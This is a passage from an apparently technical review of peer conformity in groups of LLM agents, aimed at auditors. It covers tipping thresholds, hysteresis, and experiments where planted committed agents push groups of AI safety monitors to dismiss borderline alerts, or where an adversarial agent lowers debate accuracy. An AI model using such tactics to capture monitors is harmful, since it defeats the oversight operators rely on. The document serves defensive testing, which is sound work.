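| Conformity strength β | Bias of 0.1 towards the group's position | No bias | Bias of 0.1 towards the minority's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 24% | 19% |

Stronger conformity makes a group harder to tip, because regular agents mostly follow one another. As β becomes very large, the threshold approaches 50%. But stronger conformity also makes a tipped group more likely to stay on B after the committed agents leave. The bias is small enough for this to happen in every case in the table.

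A poll would again give little warning that the group is about to tip. With β = 2 and no bias, 82% of the regular agents still choose A at that point.

### What happens when the committed agents leave

De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding committed agents to groups of 50 regular agents and later removing them. In one experiment, the regular agents used Gemma 3 27B and initially supported "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". They switched after the researchers added 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification", which made up 41% of the enlarged group, and they kept their new position after the committed agents were removed.

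When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents, or 82% of the enlarged group, had no lasting effect. The regular agents went back to supporting renewable energy because their bias toward it was too strong for the group to stay with non-renewable energy.

A group shows hysteresis when it stays in its new position after the pressure that moved it has gone. De Marzo and colleagues traced this by gradually changing z from 0.6 in favour of one opinion to 0.6 in favour of the other, and then back. With the same committed agents present, a group could favour either opinion, depending on which one it had favoured before. The agents had no memory, so the group's history was preserved only in the list of current opinions that each agent read.

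The ratios at which groups changed sides clustered around the predicted values, and in some cases a committed minority of less than 10% of agents was enough to change the group's side. But the sweeps allowed only 50 updates at each value of z. If each update involved one agent, as in the main simulations, a regular agent had about one chance to change its opinion before z changed. Since groups change slowly near a tipping point, some of the measured thresholds may be too high.

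Hysteresis also appeared in a study that told agents what they already believed. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured two response curves, one for adopting a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and one for keeping it. In simulated groups of 30 agents, the researchers increased the number of permanent believers until everyone accepted the forecast, then reduced that number to zero, and the group still believed the forecast. Implausible forecasts needed more permanent believers to take hold, but agents who accepted them kept them just as firmly.

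The number of peers needed also depended on how the prompt described them. A plausible forecast needed the support of three out of ten peers if they were described as experts, but more than nine if they were described as unreliable. Agents whose prompt made them highly sceptical never adopted any forecast. Banerjee and Moghaddas used models with only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and no agent could look up the weather. Still, removing a compromised monitor may not undo its influence, so an operator should also test whether the group recovers.

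### What bare opinions leave out

De Marzo and colleagues' agents received no evidence or arguments and had no record of their previous answers. The researchers also turned reasoning off in the Qwen3 and Gemini models and set it to the minimum in GPT-5 mini. Most real groups differ in at least one of these ways.

Seeing its own earlier answer can greatly change how often an agent gives in to its peers. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three scripted peers on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89% when the researchers hid it. Two of the other three models also gave in more often when the answer was hidden, but Llama 3.1 8B gave in less often, with its rate falling from 90% to 71%. De Marzo and colleagues' method may therefore overestimate conformity for some models and underestimate it for others.

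Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, did show agents their earlier answers and still found S-shaped response curves. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o mini could change when only a minority did, though both models are now old. The threshold also depended on whether the agent was moving from yes to no or from no to yes, so an auditor should measure both directions.

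Evidence matters too. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models on questions with known answers. They took the questions each model had answered correctly by itself and added peers who gave a wrong answer. This is how often the models switched to that answer:

| Peers | General knowledge | Hard science | Obscure facts |
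|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Four, all wrong | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Some of the models' correct answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to give up. But the models also gave up answers they had kept against one wrong peer. When they faced four wrong peers, they abandoned about a seventh of these answers on general knowledge questions and a third on hard science questions.

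Peers who said they were certain persuaded the models less than peers who only stated the answer, while peers who added a one-line reason persuaded them slightly more. This fits the results on people, who often found rigid minorities less convincing. It suggests that an auditor should worry more about a committed agent that gives plausible reasons than about one that insists it is right.

A single correct dissenter reduced conformity, as an ally did in Asch's experiments. But *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites an earlier study in which one correct dissenter made most models conform more on multiple-choice questions. So adding an honest dissenter to a group is not a dependable safeguard.

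De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within the same family tended to follow the majority more closely, though the effect was strong in only one of three families. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between size and conformity, but more accurate models conformed less on the multiple-choice questions. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A bare choice between opinions has no correct answer, so a better model may follow the majority more closely because it reads the list of peers more accurately. On a factual question, a better model can more often answer correctly without relying on its peers.

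Reasoning helps a model respond to its peers when it can work out the answer itself. Hussain and Nielbo asked models to reason before answering general-knowledge questions. On subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, they kept 7 percentage points more of their correct answers and were 10 points more likely to accept a correction when their peers were right. On hard science and obscure facts, they resisted wrong peers more but also rejected more correct ones. A borderline alert probably belongs with the harder questions, because nobody can derive the right verdict from the evidence in the log.

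An agent's bias may also look different once a discussion starts. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, estimated each agent's bias from records of earlier discussions. These estimates improved predictions of new discussions among Llama 3.1 70B agents but worsened them for gpt-oss-20b, so forecasts based on a group's normal logs need to be checked for each model.

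### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still conform to their peers, at least when the choice is close. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose from a list of options, first alone and then after seeing one, two, five or ten peers all pick the less popular of two words.

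When the model had often used two words itself, one peer choosing the less popular word raised its share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten peers raised it by 49. With ten peers, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Going from five peers to ten made little difference on average. When the peers chose a word that the model had never used but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, ten of them raised that word's share by 30 points. They had almost no effect when the unused word gave the sentence a largely different meaning.

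Following others is fine when the choice is between near-synonyms. The peers were also unanimous, so the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to a divided group or give a value of β. But it does suggest that a committed minority is much more likely to sway a group on a borderline alert than on an obvious theft. An auditor who measures response curves only on clear cases would probably miss the problem.

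Newer models don't consistently resist peer influence more or less than older ones. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues assigned each agent a strong position for or against electric-car subsidies. Without peers, every agent from the five models tested stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. In discussion, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents still formed two separate camps, GPT-5.6 Sol agents moved much closer together, and 40% of Claude Opus 5 agents left their assigned side.

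These results come from a few runs per model on one policy question, although the models ranked similarly on a second question. They give operators a reason to remeasure the response curve whenever they change the model. They also show that telling an agent to hold a position doesn't necessarily make it committed. A devil's advocate may stop objecting after a few rounds, so a test that plants such agents has to check that they keep to their position.

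### Whether a changed answer is a changed view

A response curve records what agents say in a group, which can differ from what they would say in private. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents into discussions of social norms and workplace policies. The instructions gave 16 of them private reasons to oppose the policy. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these opponents made neutral or supportive statements in the discussion.

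The prompt had told the agents that they wanted to fit in and that most others approved. Without those two instructions, the conformity rate was still 52–92%. This rate counts neutral statements as conformity, so it is higher than it would be if only open agreement counted. When one agent openly objected and asked whether anyone else agreed, a wave of opposition followed in at most 26% of the scenarios for seven of the eight models. A committed minority might therefore maintain the appearance of majority support for a position that most of the group has reasons to oppose.

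*Silent Dissent* tests whether agents still represent the intermediate step in a question after giving in to their peers. It uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words the model is close to producing. For example, when an agent gave the peers' wrong answer to a question about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, the tool showed whether "Spain" was still among those words. In three of four models, the intermediate step appeared clearly more often than an unrelated country. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was clear only when the agent couldn't see its own earlier answer.

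Strengthening the original intermediate step inside the model sometimes brought the original answer back. It did so in up to 41% of trials with one Qwen model and 19% with another, compared with 8% and 9% for strengthening an unrelated step. It had no such effect in the Gemma and Llama models. At least in the Qwen models, some agents that had given in could still use the reasoning behind their first answer. The method can't detect every hidden disagreement, because agents ordered to state a particular answer often showed no trace of the original step either. Voting based on the answers that agents seemed to represent internally was generally no more accurate than voting based on the answers they stated.

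The opposite mismatch is more worrying for an auditor. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three of them committed to a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every regular agent for its answer in a separate call that the others couldn't see.

Without committed agents, 0.6% of regular agents privately gave the false answer at the end. This rose to 45% with one committed agent and 60% with three. With three, regular agents publicly endorsed the false answer in only 20% of their turns, but gave it privately after 52% of them. In most of the other turns, they hedged or ignored the claim. The group would have seemed mostly unconvinced to someone reading the discussion, yet on average about four of the seven regular agents ended with the false answer, enough to win a majority vote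 together with the three committed agents.

When Huang and colleagues asked the agents for their own view, the agents kept 86% of their false answers, so they weren't just reporting what the group had said. This resembles Moscovici's claim that minorities change private judgments more than public ones, but the reason may be simpler. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and they may have treated a repeated claim in their input like information from a reference book.

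The two kinds of mismatch probably come from differences in the tasks. YS gave agents a view and, in the main experiment, a wish to fit in, so they had something to hide. Huang and colleagues gave their regular agents no view to defend and asked about facts, many of them obscure. An auditor can't tell in advance which pattern a group will show, so it makes sense to collect private answers throughout the discussion. About 80% of the eventual false answers had appeared by the fourth round, so checking only at the end would be too late to prevent them.

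Private answers also give a response curve from a live discussion. With three committed agents present, a regular agent's chance of adopting the false answer in a given round rose from 9% when no other regular agent held it to 66% when five or more did. This curve probably exaggerates how much converts influence their peers, because more believable false answers would win more converts even without that influence. Trials with invented peers avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses how many peers hold each answer.

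### When agreement overstates agreement

Groups of AI agents also reach full agreement more often than groups of people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. An agent replaced each participant and started with that person's answer.

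Between 24% and 57% of human groups ended in full agreement, depending on how Shao counted people who never spoke or never submitted a final answer. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, the share was 51%. Agents replaying those groups reached full agreement 85% of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% of the time in its reasoning mode. A comparison of 98 groups that counted only the answers people submitted gave almost the same gaps, 34 and 44 percentage points. Shao chose these two comparisons after seeing the results. The comparison planned in advance gave larger gaps, partly because it counted silent people as disagreeing.

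Agreement was a poor indicator of accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 99% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) also found that language models followed their peers more closely than people did. A single switch to a worse majority answer could turn a group's gain from discussion into a loss.

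Not all of this agreement came from peer influence. Shao also ran the groups with the other agents' messages hidden. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on agents reading each other's messages. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, even though the agents had started from different people's answers. They were copies of one model and mostly reasoned their way to the same answer separately. Twelve monitors that reason alike could therefore all dismiss an alert without persuading each other. To find out whether a minority caused the verdict, an auditor also has to run the group with its messages hidden.

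## Testing an agent group with planted committed agents

A response curve predicts how a group should behave, but agents in a real group also read each other's reasons, remember earlier rounds and react to changes they helped cause. An auditor can check the prediction by planting committed agents in a copy of the group, where no real alert depends on the outcome. A short script that always returns the same answer works better than a model told to hold a position, because the model may change its answer.

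### The order of the test

The test has six steps:

1. Run the group without committed agents and record how often it reaches the position they will push.
2. Decide what will count as capture.
3. Plant committed minorities of several sizes, pushing each position in turn.
4. Repeat every condition many times.
5. Remove or replace the committed agents.
6. Keep the group running to see whether it returns to its earlier behaviour and stays there.

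The baseline matters because a group may move towards the minority's position even without committed agents. In one experiment, Magistrali and Shani let groups of twelve monitors run for 15 rounds, copied each group's state, and continued one copy with six committed agents and the other with none. Across six pairs, the regular monitors' average probability of dismissing the alert was 70% with committed agents and 56% without them, so the attack added 14 percentage points. A lone monitor dismissed the same alert about 34% of the time. An auditor who used that figure as the baseline would have attributed about 36 points to the attack, more than twice its actual effect.

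If the auditor defines capture after seeing the results, the same data can support almost any conclusion. Magistrali and Shani rescored the six attacked runs under nine definitions. All six counted as captured when the definition required at least five of the six regular monitors to choose dismissal for three rounds in a row. Requiring five rounds in a row reduced the count to three, and requiring all six monitors for five rounds reduced it to zero.

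The test needs many runs because a few without capture are weak evidence that a group is resistant. If a group resists capture in all of four runs, the true capture rate could still be as high as 53%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That limit falls to 26% after ten runs without capture and below 5% after 59. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) set a good example in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* by running 200 simulations at each minority size. They defined the critical share as the smallest minority share at which at least half of the runs switched. Two hundred runs at each size would be expensive with live models, but an auditor can use a few runs to find roughly where the group starts to switch, then do the remaining runs near that size.

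### Thresholds in naming games

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* measured the critical mass in groups of 24 or 48 agents playing a naming game. In each interaction, two agents chose between the letters Q and M without seeing each other's choice. Under the rules in the prompt, a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. The prompt also listed the agent's last five interactions for most models and the last three for Llama 3 70B. The researchers first filled every agent's memory with one letter, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other.

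M was the stronger convention for every model, meaning that groups starting with empty memories settled on it more often than on Q. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each letter, with their share of the whole group:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M (stronger) | To overturn Q (weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
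| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Claude's figure is close to the threshold that Centola and colleagues found in people, but the others range from no committed agents to two-thirds of the group, which is a majority. All four models are now old, and each figure comes from ten runs (three for Llama 3 70B), so the exact percentages matter less than how much they vary. No single threshold applies to all AI agents, and three of the four models don't have a single threshold of their own.

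The zero in the table shows why a test needs a baseline run with no planted agents. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on Q soon switched to M on their own. Without a baseline, an auditor who planted one agent committed to M would have concluded that it converted the other 23.

Testing a single agent wouldn't have revealed this preference. On its first move, with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups that started from scratch settled on M. The preference appeared only once agents had a history. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Each agent's bias towards M put more Ms into other agents' memories, which amplified the bias across the group.

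### Group size, challengers and connections

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) give auditors a reason to be careful about testing a small copy of a large group to save money. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, which let them simulate very large groups without calling the model again.

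None of these groups contained committed agents, but size alone could change the result. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred the word "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In small groups, luck in the first few rounds often decided which word the group chose. For each model and word pair, groups above a certain size always settled on the same word if they reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000. For two word pairs, large groups of Llama agents never reached agreement.

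Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the critical mass also changes with group size before levelling off. It can rise or fall as the group grows, so a small copy might look safer or more vulnerable than the real group. In small groups it also varies a lot from run to run, which is another reason to repeat the test.

The same study measured thresholds between every pair of eight conventions. In large simulated groups of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some changes happened with no committed agents, and others were impossible with any number of them. Adding a third option that nobody promoted lowered the threshold in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. A test therefore needs to offer every answer the real group can give. If monitors can escalate, dismiss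 or ask for more data, a test with only the first two options might overstate how large a committed minority the group can resist.

The critical share also depends on which agents interact. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on networks in which a few agents had far more connections than the rest. The median critical share was 16% when they placed committed agents at random, 3% when they gave them the best-connected positions, and 35% when they gave them the least-connected ones. Even with random placement, the share varied between networks. For Phi-4, overturning the weaker convention took a median of 26% when any agent could meet any other, and 10% when each agent had only four neighbours. For Llama's stronger convention, the share rose from 24% to 31%. An auditor should copy the group's actual connections, since these results don't show whether testing a new model on a different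 network would overestimate or underestimate the share.

### Twelve monitors and a borderline alert

Magistrali and Shani's monitors also had evidence to weigh, unlike agents choosing between two letters, where there is no right answer. Twelve monitors, all running Llama 3.1 8B, met in random pairs, with twelve pairings per round. Each monitor chose to escalate or dismiss without seeing its partner's current choice, then added the result to its memory of its last five interactions. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced between one and six monitors with committed agents that always dismissed.

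Each run used one of six alerts. A monitor working alone dismissed the most suspicious alert, which had incomplete logs, about 1% of the time and a documented false alarm 89% of the time. Most tests used one of two alerts from the middle of this range that described nearly identical backups. In the "missing-log" alert, one minor log entry was absent, while in the "complete-log" alert, that entry had arrived late and matched the other records.

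The researchers wanted to forecast the effect of an attack using only logs of normal operation. For each logged decision, they counted the dismissals, d, among the five partner choices in the monitor's memory, then averaged the probability of dismissal for each value of d. The resulting response curve, g(d), comes from a working group rather than from trials with invented peers.

Committed agents make dismissals more common in everyone's memory. Suppose k of the N agents are committed and each regular monitor dismisses with probability m. The chance that a monitor's partner dismisses is

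φ = [k + (N − k − 1)m] / (N − 1)

If the five remembered choices are independent, the average response of the regular monitors is

F(m) = Σ (d = 0 to 5) C(5, d) × φ^d × (1 − φ)^(5−d) × g(d)

The forecast is the value of m at which F(m) = m, because at that value the regular monitors' behaviour produces memories that lead them to keep behaving the same way.

For the missing-log alert, g(d) is 21% with no remembered dismissals, then 22%, 27%, 35%, 49% and 66% with one to five. The equation gives a dismissal probability of about 24% without committed agents and 48% with six.

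Magistrali and Shani tested the method on the complete-log alert. They chose the type of model partly from attacks they had already seen, with one, three and six committed agents, but they wrote down their forecasts for two, four and five before running those attacks. The forecasts used a slightly simpler formula for φ that counts a monitor among its own partners.

| Committed agents out of twelve | Forecast dismissal probability | Measured |
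|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The forecasts' largest error was less than 0.8 percentage points, but the range of outcomes was narrow. Guessing 65% every time would also have met the study's standard of being within five points, with an average error of 2.9 points compared with 0.6 for the forecasts. Guessing that the attack would change nothing would have been wrong by 11 points on average.

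The method did much worse on the missing-log alert. With six committed agents, the forecasts for the last three rounds of attack were 43% after five rounds and 48% after thirty, but the measured values were 58% and 60%. One likely reason is that the formula counts dismissals but ignores arguments. With three committed agents, it predicts a rise of about 9 points for this alert. The actual rise was 7 points when the three dismissed silently and 21 when they gave an expert-sounding reason. This explanation is tentative because only four runs used silent agents, and because the method did much better on the complete-log alert, where the committed agents also gave reasons. Still, an auditor who plants silent agents may seriously underestimate the influence of agents that argue.

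### Larger groups and a written rule

The share of committed agents mattered much more than their number. With a third of the group committed, regular monitors dismissed the complete-log alert with a probability of about 63% in groups of 12, 24 and 48. With half committed, the probabilities were 69%, 68% and 67%. Forecasts based on the logs of the twelve-monitor groups were about three points too high in all these conditions. This error was within the five-point standard, but in 8 of 12 conditions, including some without an attack, the measured average fell below the narrower range the researchers expected from chance.

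A test on twelve agents can therefore give useful information about a group of 48, at least about this model's average response to this alert. Flint and colleagues' results on group size make it unsafe to assume the same for other models.

Magistrali and Shani also tested an alert with a clear answer. An audit record was missing, and a written policy required escalation whenever that happened. The regular monitors' probability of dismissing the alert was 1.1% without committed agents, and it stayed at 1.1% when six of the twelve agents were committed and dismissed the alert silently. It rose to 4.9% when the six also argued for dismissal. No group came close to capture, so the rule worked well. But a 4.9% chance of breaking it might still matter to an organisation that handles thousands of such alerts and lets a single monitor close one.

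### Average opinion and official decisions

A steadily rising average may not show when a group will change sides. For the complete-log alert, Magistrali and Shani first ran four 20-round trials at each minority size. With one to six committed agents, 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 and 4 of the four trials ended in capture, respectively.

The drop at five committed agents may come partly from rounding. The study's 75% standard for capture required six of eight regular monitors when four agents were committed, but six of seven, or 86%, when five were. In small groups, a fixed percentage can make the test stricter at some minority sizes than at others, so it helps to define capture as a number of agents for each minority size.

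The definition also left out most of the minority's effect on a vote. Of eight runs with three committed agents, only two met the definition of capture within 20 rounds. Suppose the group had instead decided by majority, with each regular monitor voting independently. Without committed agents, each monitor had a 53% chance of choosing dismissal, so dismissal would get the seven votes it needed 47% of the time. Three guaranteed votes would raise that to 80% even if the committed agents persuaded nobody. In the experiment, the regular monitors' chance of choosing dismissal also rose to 61%, which would make dismissal win 91% of the time.

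An auditor should therefore score the official decision separately from the regular agents' opinions. For this alert, most of the damage would come directly from the three votes, and making the monitors harder to persuade would not reduce that part.

Logs gave little warning of capture. Growing fluctuations sometimes precede a sudden change in a system, so Magistrali and Shani looked for them in 84 runs. They set an alarm based on these fluctuations to go off falsely in at most 10% of quiet periods, and it went off before only 1 of 18 captures.

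### Removing the committed agents

To test recovery, Magistrali and Shani planted six committed agents, waited for capture, and then tried three remedies. They replaced the six with new monitors that had empty memories, turned them into regular monitors that remembered the capture, or removed them and left the other six to continue. They ran each remedy four times.

In all twelve runs, the monitors that had been regular throughout left the captured state within nine rounds. By the end, the average dismissal probability was between 52% and 55% for each remedy, close to the level before the attack. Individual groups were less consistent. The group ended within five percentage points of its own starting level in all four runs with replacements and three of the four with converted agents, but in only one of the four with removals.

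All four groups with removals also relapsed into capture, 48 to 56 rounds after the committed agents left. After only 30 rounds of follow-up, the researchers would have counted all four as successful recoveries. The other groups didn't relapse, but the researchers followed them for only 55 or 60 rounds, compared with 90 for the groups with removals.

The relapses may have happened by chance rather than as a delayed effect of the attack, because the alert was so borderline that groups sometimes met the definition of capture without any committed agents. In the experiment that continued copies of the same group, three of the six copies without committed agents met it within 60 rounds. An auditor should therefore compare relapses with an equally long run of a group that was never attacked. If that group meets the definition just as often, the problem is the alert or the prompt, and removing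 agents won't fix it.

An eight-run repeat of the replacement test was inconclusive. The final average was in the expected range, but it never stayed near the starting level for five rounds in a row, and only half of the groups returned to within five points of where they began. In another test, the length of the attack made almost no difference. After replacement, groups ended at 53% whether six committed agents had pushed them for 5 rounds or 30. On the missing-log alert, the final average was 25% after the shorter attack and 23% after the longer one, a slightly larger gap than the limit the researchers had set.

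### Why some groups recover and others don't

The monitors drifted back, whereas some of De Marzo and colleagues' groups showed hysteresis. The slope of the response curve can explain the difference. Suppose two copies of a group differ only in their current share of dismissals, by ten points. If that gap is smaller after everyone responds, the copies become more alike each round and eventually reach the same level, regardless of where they started. If the gap grows, they move apart and can settle on opposite sides.

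With a memory of five, the slope can't exceed five times the largest jump between neighbouring values of g(d). For the missing-log alert, the largest jump is 17 points, from four remembered dismissals to five, so the slope is at most about 0.86. For the complete-log alert, it is at most 0.90. Both limits are below 1, so the fitted model has only one stable level for each number of committed agents. An attack raises that level, and removing the attackers brings it back down.

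A slope below 1 still amplifies an attack, because each converted monitor influences others. A small push on a group with slope S eventually moves it by 1 / (1 − S) times the direct effect. Without committed agents, the slope at the complete-log group's usual level was 0.47, so the group's reactions would nearly double the effect of a small push.

In De Marzo and colleagues' model, the steepest slope is the conformity strength, β, which was above 1 for many opinion pairs. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* adds that when β is just above 1 and there is no bias, the two stable positions are mild majorities. The difference between the two sides' shares is roughly √(3(β − 1)), so at β = 1.03 a group would settle at about 65% to 35%. Such a group might stay on the wrong side without ever looking as if the committed agents had taken it over.

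The monitors' margin of safety is small. Magistrali and Shani's 95% interval for the limit on the complete-log alert runs from 0.78 to 1.02, so the data don't rule out a slope above 1. The limit also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses between possible answers. The tests used a temperature of 0.7. The researchers calculate that lowering it to 0.5 would raise the limit to 1.03, and lowering it to 0.2 would raise it to 1.19. A limit above 1 wouldn't prove that groups could get stuck, and nobody ran the groups at those settings. But operators often lower the temperature to make agents more consistent, and those who do should repeat the recovery test.

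Naming-game agents respond much more steeply because an agent that remembers only one word nearly always repeats it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues found that the new convention often survived after the committed agents left, and that the regular agents could finish switching without them. When three conventions were available, removing the committed agents early let a convention that the minority wasn't promoting take over in 3% to 13% of cases. A follow-up should therefore record which position the group ends up with as well as whether it has abandoned the minority's.

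### When stubborn agents barely move the average

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about committed minorities. He measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another participant's estimate, and used the results to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Up to 10% of the agents were stubborn, meaning their confidence always returned to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

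Making 10% of the agents stubborn changed the final average by at most 0.15. But the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 100% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B, and only from 91% to 70% for Qwen2.5-7B. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents split a group rather than take it over, which makes them more like blockers.

Some of that fragmentation may come from how consensus was measured. A run counted as consensus if the standard deviation of the agents' confidence was below 0.12. If the calculation included the stubborn agents, a group in which the other 90% agreed perfectly on 0.5 would have a standard deviation of 0.135 and fail. This can't explain all of the fragmentation, because Llama agents were already highly confident of true claims and still reached no consensus on them. But an auditor who measures agreement should leave out the planted agents, because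 their own scores may otherwise be mistaken for an effect on the others.

The results conflict less than they seem to. A minority of 10% would also have failed in six of the eight naming-game conditions in the table above. Dhayalkar didn't test larger minorities, so his results don't show that agents on a scale of confidence have no tipping point. The set-ups also differ in several ways that probably matter:

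- An agent choosing between two options has to switch completely or not at all, and a switch gives its peers a full vote for the other side. On a scale, it can move from 0.4 to 0.45, which puts little new pressure on anyone.
- The prompts in the naming games and the monitor study rewarded matching a partner. Dhayalkar's prompt asked only for a calibrated estimate, so his agents had no reason to join a growing minority for its own sake.
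- A monitor remembered five partners at once, and several of them might be committed. Dhayalkar's agents heard from one neighbour per round, who was a regular agent about 90% of the time, and kept no record of earlier neighbours.
- Some models drifted towards a particular answer whatever the others thought. For the two smallest Qwen models, groups that began with an average confidence of 0.3 ended in the same place as groups that began at 0.7, which left stubborn agents little to change.

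When the disagreement was large, agents also moved away from the estimate they heard in 5% to 24% of exchanges, depending on the model. Mugny's rigid minorities occasionally provoked a similar reaction. Such reactions would reduce the influence of a stubborn agent whose position was far from everyone else's.

None of these studies varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The monitor study suggests that two options and a reward for agreeing aren't enough to make a change permanent, since its groups had both and still tended to recover. In Dhayalkar's study, the stubborn agents influenced only simulated agents, and the live groups of twelve had no stubborn members.

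An auditor should test the group on the kind of answer it gives in practice. If monitors report a risk score that software later turns into a decision, a small change in the average score may look harmless but move many alerts across the cut-off.

### How a test can mislead

Short runs make a group look safer than it is. In groups of 24 monitors, eight committed agents had captured the group in two of six runs by round 20 and in four by round 60. In the naming-game study, a minority usually had 30 rounds to win, so some of the thresholds might be lower with more time. If the real group works on a task for 200 rounds, the test should last at least that long.

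A result from one model may not apply to another. Magistrali and Shani tried to extend their study to Qwen, Phi and Gemma models, but these gave almost the same answer every time to nearly every alert. Two Qwen models, for example, almost always escalated the two most suspicious alerts and dismissed the other four. Without borderline alerts, the researchers could not measure a useful response curve, so they made no forecasts for these models. An auditor might mistake this consistency for resistance to peer pressure, when the test only lacked cases that were hard enough for the model.

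The order in which a prompt lists the possible answers can affect an agent's choice as much as the evidence does. When the prompt listed escalation first, a lone Llama monitor dismissed the missing-log alert 40% of the time and the complete-log alert 32% of the time. When it listed dismissal first, the monitor dismissed each alert 37% of the time. For Gemma 3 4B, changing the order moved the dismissal rate for one alert from zero to 92%. All of Magistrali and Shani's group tests listed escalation first, so their results might differ with the order reversed. Running half of the trials in each order would show whether the order affects the results.

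The software that runs the model can also affect the measurements. Magistrali and Shani sent identical requests twice and got dismissal probabilities up to four points apart when the server reused stored work from earlier requests. The differences disappeared when they turned this feature off. Many of the effects an auditor might look for are smaller than four points, so repeating some identical requests before the main test is a useful check that takes little effort.

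Testing agents only in isolation may be the most serious mistake, because it can get the direction of a difference wrong. Averaged over both answer orders, a lone monitor dismissed the missing-log alert 39% of the time and the complete-log alert 34% of the time. In groups of twelve without committed agents, the figures were about 26% for the missing-log alert and 54% for the complete-log alert. Magistrali and Shani also tried to predict the group's behaviour on the complete-log alert by showing invented histories to a single monitor, but the result was 18 points too high. The same method worked well for the alert with a written rule, where there was little disagreement to amplify. Single-agent tests are a reasonable way to check that agents know the rules, but an auditor has to run the group to learn how it handles cases where the right answer is unclear.

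## How one agent can outweigh its single vote

A threshold such as three monitors out of twelve treats committed agents as interchangeable. But one of them may argue better than the rest, write the summary that everyone else reads, or leave behind work that others copy. Any of these can give an agent much more influence than its vote does, so an auditor who only counts committed agents can underestimate the risk.

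### One persuasive agent in a debate

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of persuasion. Three copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law for three rounds, then decided by majority vote. One of the three was an adversary that defended a wrong answer throughout. Because its vote counted in every round, the change in the group's accuracy from the first round to the last roughly measures the effect of its arguments beyond that of its vote.

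With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points over the debate, depending on the subject, and the other agents' agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. Groups running one of three small open-weight models lost 9 to 25 points of accuracy. GPT-4o groups held up much better. Their regular agents agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start, and accuracy rose on two subjects and fell by about 6 points on the other two. But the same model played both sides in each debate, so GPT-4o may have been hard to persuade or bad at persuading. When the researchers gave the GPT-4o adversary stronger arguments on the questions about misconceptions, accuracy fell by 5 points instead of rising by 3.

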